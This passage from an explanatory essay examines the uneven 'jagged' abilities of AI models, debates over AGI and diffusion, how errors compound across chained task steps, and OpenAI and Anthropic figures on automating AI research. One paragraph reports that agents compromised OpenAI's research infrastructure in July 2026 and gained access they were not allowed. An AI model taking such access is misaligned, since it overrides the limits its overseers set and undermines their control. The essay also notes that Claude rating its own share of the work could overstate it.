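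These figures almost certainly overstate how often models fail at everyday questions, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would seem absurd. But the exam qualifies Mollick's claim that the gaps are no longer about simple errors. That may be true of the long, mostly text-based projects he gave Fable, but models still make simple errors when they have to look at a picture. Kelly and colleagues contrast such failures with the recent progress of language models, citing, among other examples, Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

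### Does distance from the training data explain the failures?

In his April 2025 reply to Cowen, Gary Marcus argued that language models are jagged because they reproduce what they have absorbed with minor changes. He said they do well when a prompt is close to many examples in their training data and often fail when it differs subtly from them. He had been calling models "pointillistic" for this reason since 2023 and regarded Mollick's "jagged" as another word for the same thing.

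Marcus's explanation predicts the failures on altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues provide especially good evidence for it, because they measured a model's memory of each riddle separately from its success at solving it. Without a separate measure, the explanation is hard to test, since anyone can look at which questions a model got right and say afterward that those were the ones close to its training data.

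The new exam supports Marcus less clearly. Models do still sometimes get an easy question wrong when its wording, objects or layout change, as he would expect. But they also give different answers to the same question on different tries, and the question is no further from the training data the second time. Marcus could reply that some questions are borderline, so models get them right on some tries and wrong on others, but he would still need to explain why the errors are concentrated in vision. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for both text and images, and the models did much better on the text. The errors therefore seem more likely to come from how models take in images than from how unfamiliar the questions were.

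New mathematics is even harder for his account to explain. Training data can't contain the proof of an unproved conjecture, so a model that helps to find one isn't repeating it with minor changes. Mathematicians also combine known techniques, so a defender couldn't dismiss the model's work just by saying that it does the same. And if "minor changes" can include a new proof of a famous conjecture, the phrase no longer excludes anything.

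Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the rulebook either. Rules, procedures and academic papers are among the most common kinds of document, and Fable had no trouble writing them, but it wrote far too many pages. Marcus's explanation mostly concerns whether a model can answer a prompt correctly, not whether it can tell that it should stop.

### What an average leaves out

A user wants to know whether the next answer will be right, and an average score is a poor guide to that. Joshua Gans explains why with the analogy of a bridge. The pylons stand for the AI model's knowledge, and the spans for the gaps where its answers are guesses. A person crossing the bridge spends most of the walk on the long, sagging spans. In the fuller version of his model, Gans places the pylons at random, and the average length of the span a walker is on, measured over the whole crossing, is then exactly twice the average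 length of all the spans.

The same thing can happen with test scores. Suppose Model A and Model B both score 97% on an exam. Model A makes its mistakes at random, on 3% of questions of every kind. Model B misses only the questions that involve counting objects in a picture, which make up 3% of the exam, and it gets all of those wrong. A proofreader would be much better off with Model B, but it would be useless to a warehouse manager who wanted to count stock from photographs. Neither of them could choose between the models from the score alone.

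Gans's answer is for users to learn where a model fails. That works well for Model B, whose weakness stays in one place, so the warehouse manager can find it in an afternoon and use the model for other things. It doesn't work for Model A, whose mistakes have no pattern to learn. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that real models have some of both problems, since their mistakes cluster in vision but also vary from one try to the next. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers will catch many of the mistakes that vary, but not those the model makes every time.

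## Does it matter whether the models are AGI?

Mollick ends *On Jagged AGI* with two possible futures. In one, AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies did, and it might take decades before people use it well enough to affect economic statistics. In the other, agents speed up adoption. A company that buys ordinary software has to adapt its procedures and train its staff, but an agent that could find the right form, use the company's existing programs and write to the right colleague would do much of the adapting itself. Mollick points out that the slow future assumes AI's jaggedness will never completely go away. He doesn't say which future he expects.

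Tyler Cowen expected change to be slow, even though he was convinced that o3 was AGI. In the same Marginal Revolution post, he wrote that AGI is "not much of a social event per se" and that people would need a long time to learn to use it properly. He didn't expect securities prices to move much either, since investors already knew that AI was progressing rapidly. If he is right, we would learn very little about what happens next by settling whether the models are AGI.

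### The case against a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are sceptical of claims about sudden change, made a fuller argument in May 2025 in *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that it will not be obvious when AGI has been achieved, and that its effects will not be immediate. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, a real milestone for the Manhattan Project, whose explosion left no doubt that it worked and which affected the war almost at once. The arguments over o3 support their first claim, since people used the same model and came to opposite conclusions.

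Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for the second half is diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to diffuse. People have to build useful products, train workers, reorganise firms and change laws, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet the same delays however capable it becomes. They also expect people to move to tasks that AI hasn't yet automated, which would soften any sudden loss of jobs.

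Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (what its environment lets it do). An AI might know enough to be a medical researcher, but it couldn't do the job unless society let it run large experiments on people. They think society shouldn't and won't allow this. The distinction weakens the case for Mollick's fast future, because an agent can't find its way through human systems if people keep it out, as Mollick did when he stopped Fable 5.2 from sending records requests to local governments.

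But people don't always decide how much power an agent has. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. The company could still intervene, but only after the agents had gained access they weren't supposed to have. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training on the latest models it intended to release.

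The best reply to the essay came from a reader in the comments at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called. The reader argued that AI would cross a threshold that matters when it became as good at designing and building language models as the people who do it now. AI could then improve itself, and its other abilities would quickly improve too. The reader granted that these improvements might take time to spread, but said there is already demand for things like better medical diagnosis.

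Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this. They doubt that automation can speed up AI research without limit, because the research has its own bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing, the slow collection of real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. But they admit that they could be wrong, and that self-improving AI might then cause "some discontinuities in impact". This is a large concession, since their essay's subtitle denies that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

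Their narrower claim, about AGI, still holds despite the reply. A model could be excellent at AI research and poor at much else, or it could match people at most tasks without being able to improve itself. The reader's threshold concerns one part of the capability profile, so nobody could tell whether a model had crossed it from a judgment about the whole profile.

### Will general progress outrun the weak spots?

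Mollick said in April 2025 that a good enough Jagged AGI might beat people at every task, even those it was weak at. The writer Tomas Pueyo later illustrated a similar future in an image that went viral on X. Mollick's *The Shape of AI* (December 2025) describes the image as showing human ability as mostly fixed and AI's ability as a jagged shape that is growing rapidly. Once that shape covers everything people can do, its unevenness no longer matters. An AI could then run a vending machine better than any human, even if that were its weakest skill.

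By then, Mollick had become more doubtful. He thought AI might become extremely smart without ever covering the whole range of human tasks, because some weaknesses could persist while everything else improved. His example was long-term memory, where GPT-5 had scored no better than GPT-4 in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, whereas Pueyo's picture requires weak areas to improve too.

A small gap in a model's abilities can keep it from finishing a large task alone. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with careful prompting and support, reproduced and updated an issue of twelve Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. It took two days instead of roughly twelve years of human work, and the AI was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. Although these limits accounted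 for less than 1% of the errors, Mollick concludes that the process still needs a human expert.

Some bottlenecks don't depend on AI's abilities. If AI finds promising drugs ten times faster, researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials, give them the drug and wait. This goes beyond the April remark, because even an AI that beat humans at every task in drug research would have to wait. Mollick's two essays are consistent, since in April he said only that a jagged AI *might* win everywhere. But the December essay gives reasons why that could take a long time, and why the world might change slowly even after it happened.

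Mollick thinks AI progress can come in sudden jumps. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian who noticed that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. Companies concentrate on such a problem, and when they solve it, the whole system can improve quickly. For example, AI models had been able to summarise a book for over a year, but their slides were dull because the models had to build them in code. The slides suddenly improved when Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image model good enough to draw each slide as a picture.

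An AI can sometimes gain a missing ability without a better model. In the Cochrane study, someone could have given the AI an email account in an afternoon. That would have been a change in power, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

Helen Toner's October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives more general reasons to expect unevenness to last. Toner works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding, but scoring a business strategy is much harder because its results take years to appear. Models also need the relevant information in a form they can read. A codebase is already text, but a colleague of Toner's who manages the centre's finances has to know which Georgetown web portal to use, which guidance is out of date, and whom to ask for an exception.

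Toner adds that some AI systems, such as those used in the military or customer service, face people who are trying to make them fail, which an AI assisting a scientist rarely does. Physical work is another source of unevenness, even in jobs that look purely mental. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop and works out why they don't quite fit. In theory a senior colleague could advise him over video, but Toner doubts that an AI without decades of hands-on experience would do this well.

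Some of these reasons are likely to last longer than others. Missing information may be a temporary problem, because a company can organize its guidance or give an agent access to its portals. Slow feedback is harder to fix, because a faster model doesn't make a five-year strategy play out any sooner. Toner doesn't claim that any of these limits is permanent. She thinks AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks and may be very disruptive in the meantime. She also says that people who expect automated AI research to fill the gaps might be right. She disagrees with people who focus only on the end result and ignore the order in which abilities arrive.

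### Ten steps in a row

One weak spot can hold back a capable system. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an AI does each of the first nine correctly 99% of the time but the tenth only 50% of the time. If one error ruins the job, nobody corrects errors, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing the job is the product of the ten success rates.

| | Nine steps | Weak step | Average per step | Whole job |
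|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 99% | 50% | 94% | 46% |
| AI perfects the nine | 100% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| AI improves at the weak step | 99% | 95% | 99% | 87% |
| A person does the weak step | 99% | 99% | 99% | 90% |

At the start, the AI would score 94% on a benchmark that averaged the ten steps, yet it fails at the job more often than not. Improving the weakest step alone nearly doubles the success rate, while perfecting the other nine barely helps.

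The last row assumes a person who succeeds at the weak step 99% of the time. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) uses the same multiplication to argue that jaggedness need not delay the benefits of AI, provided someone can cheaply send each step to the person or the AI, whichever does it better. He adds that some jobs are too messy to divide this way, although companies will have a strong incentive to reorganise them so they can be divided. His argument also gives a reason not to judge AI by its worst ability, because by the time a very uneven AI matches people at its weakest task, it will be far ahead of them at most others.

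A person can also improve the result by checking only the weak step and having the AI retry it once after a failure. That step's success rate then rises from 50% to 75%, and the whole job's rises from 46% to 69%. This works only if the AI's mistakes vary between attempts.

The time spent checking can also make progress look slow and then sudden, so a company could ignore years of real improvement and then adopt AI all at once. Suppose a person needs ten hours to do the whole job by hand and five hours to check a finished version, and the AI starts again until a version passes. At a success rate of 46%, the person checks 2.2 versions on average, which takes about eleven hours, so the company is better off without AI. If the AI perfects the nine strong steps, checking takes ten hours and the company still gains nothing. If the weak step instead reaches 95%, the time falls to just under six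 hours.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds an economic model around this idea. In its example, a data scientist lets AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and checks only the report. The check takes the same effort however many steps come before it. Once AI is fairly reliable, it can therefore make sense to hand over even a step that a person does better, because having the person do it would break the chain and require another check. Small improvements in AI may change nothing for a while, until a longer chain becomes worthwhile and the company reorganises the work around it.

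Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in records of how people use AI. The steps that AI performs tend to be next to each other, and AI is more likely to do the same kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. This supports the idea that the order of the work matters, but it doesn't show that any industry is close to a sudden change.

A low success rate matters much less when checking the results takes almost no effort. Coey's example is a mathematical proof, since one correct proof solves the problem no matter how many attempts failed first. This may partly explain why AI could help prove famous conjectures while still falling short of Epoch AI's standard for ordinary office work.

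### AI research inside the companies

If a fast take-off happens in the way the reader at AI Snake Oil described, it should appear first in AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on its researchers' use of coding agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, working without human help, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

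Those are large gains for seven months, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If they had learned to hand over tasks that agents do well, the success rate would have risen without any improvement in the models. The figures would understate the improvement if researchers had instead begun assigning harder tasks.

The rates also varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, agents would complete both about 20% of the time, and perfect monitoring would raise that only to 25%.

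OpenAI describes its research in similar terms in its September report. It says new capabilities depend on many steps going right together, from designing an improvement to building it into a main training run, and that a failure at any step can hold up the rest. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. People still often corrected the agents, intervening at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

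Anthropic measured how much of its research AI was "leading", meaning that AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, explains that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in each on a scale that Epoch AI had proposed.

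By this estimate, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously. The change is too large to dismiss, but a Claude model made the ratings, and the result would be inflated if it overrated Claude's part in the work. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like this one from within the company.

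The 26% is also a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about a third faster. The gain could be larger, because Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work and may have sped up the parts that people led. It could also be smaller, if researchers spent the time they saved waiting for computing power or checking Claude's results.

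For a fast take-off, each generation of models would have to speed up work on the next by enough to overcome the remaining bottlenecks, and neither company's figures measure that. OpenAI names computing power as one limit that may matter more as others disappear. But the 25% success rate on serving code does not guarantee slow progress, since the ten-step example shows how much can change when one weak step improves. Measuring progress may not get easier either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities AI research depends on were also becoming harder to measure.

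### Growth and productivity

Outside the AI companies, the evidence so far fits slow diffusion better. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman estimated AI's effect on the US economy in November 2026, using the Federal Reserve's main economic model to work out what would have happened without the surge in data centre construction. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mostly because companies imported the equipment. Adding the stock market boom that came with it brings the effect to about 0.6%.

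The 0.3% reflects money spent on building AI, not how useful AI is. The same money spent on data centres that nobody used would have produced the same figure. Furman left productivity out of the simulation. He believes AI is beginning to raise it a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that firms were adopting AI rapidly but that most used it lightly or not at all. They thought AI had had only a small effect on overall productivity so far, and that the recent rise in productivity probably had older causes.

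Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted that. But the early part of a fast take-off could look the same, because a company that hardly uses AI can't become much more productive with it, and a sudden advance in a few laboratories would take time to reach everyone else. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, five months before Mollick tried Fable 5.2.
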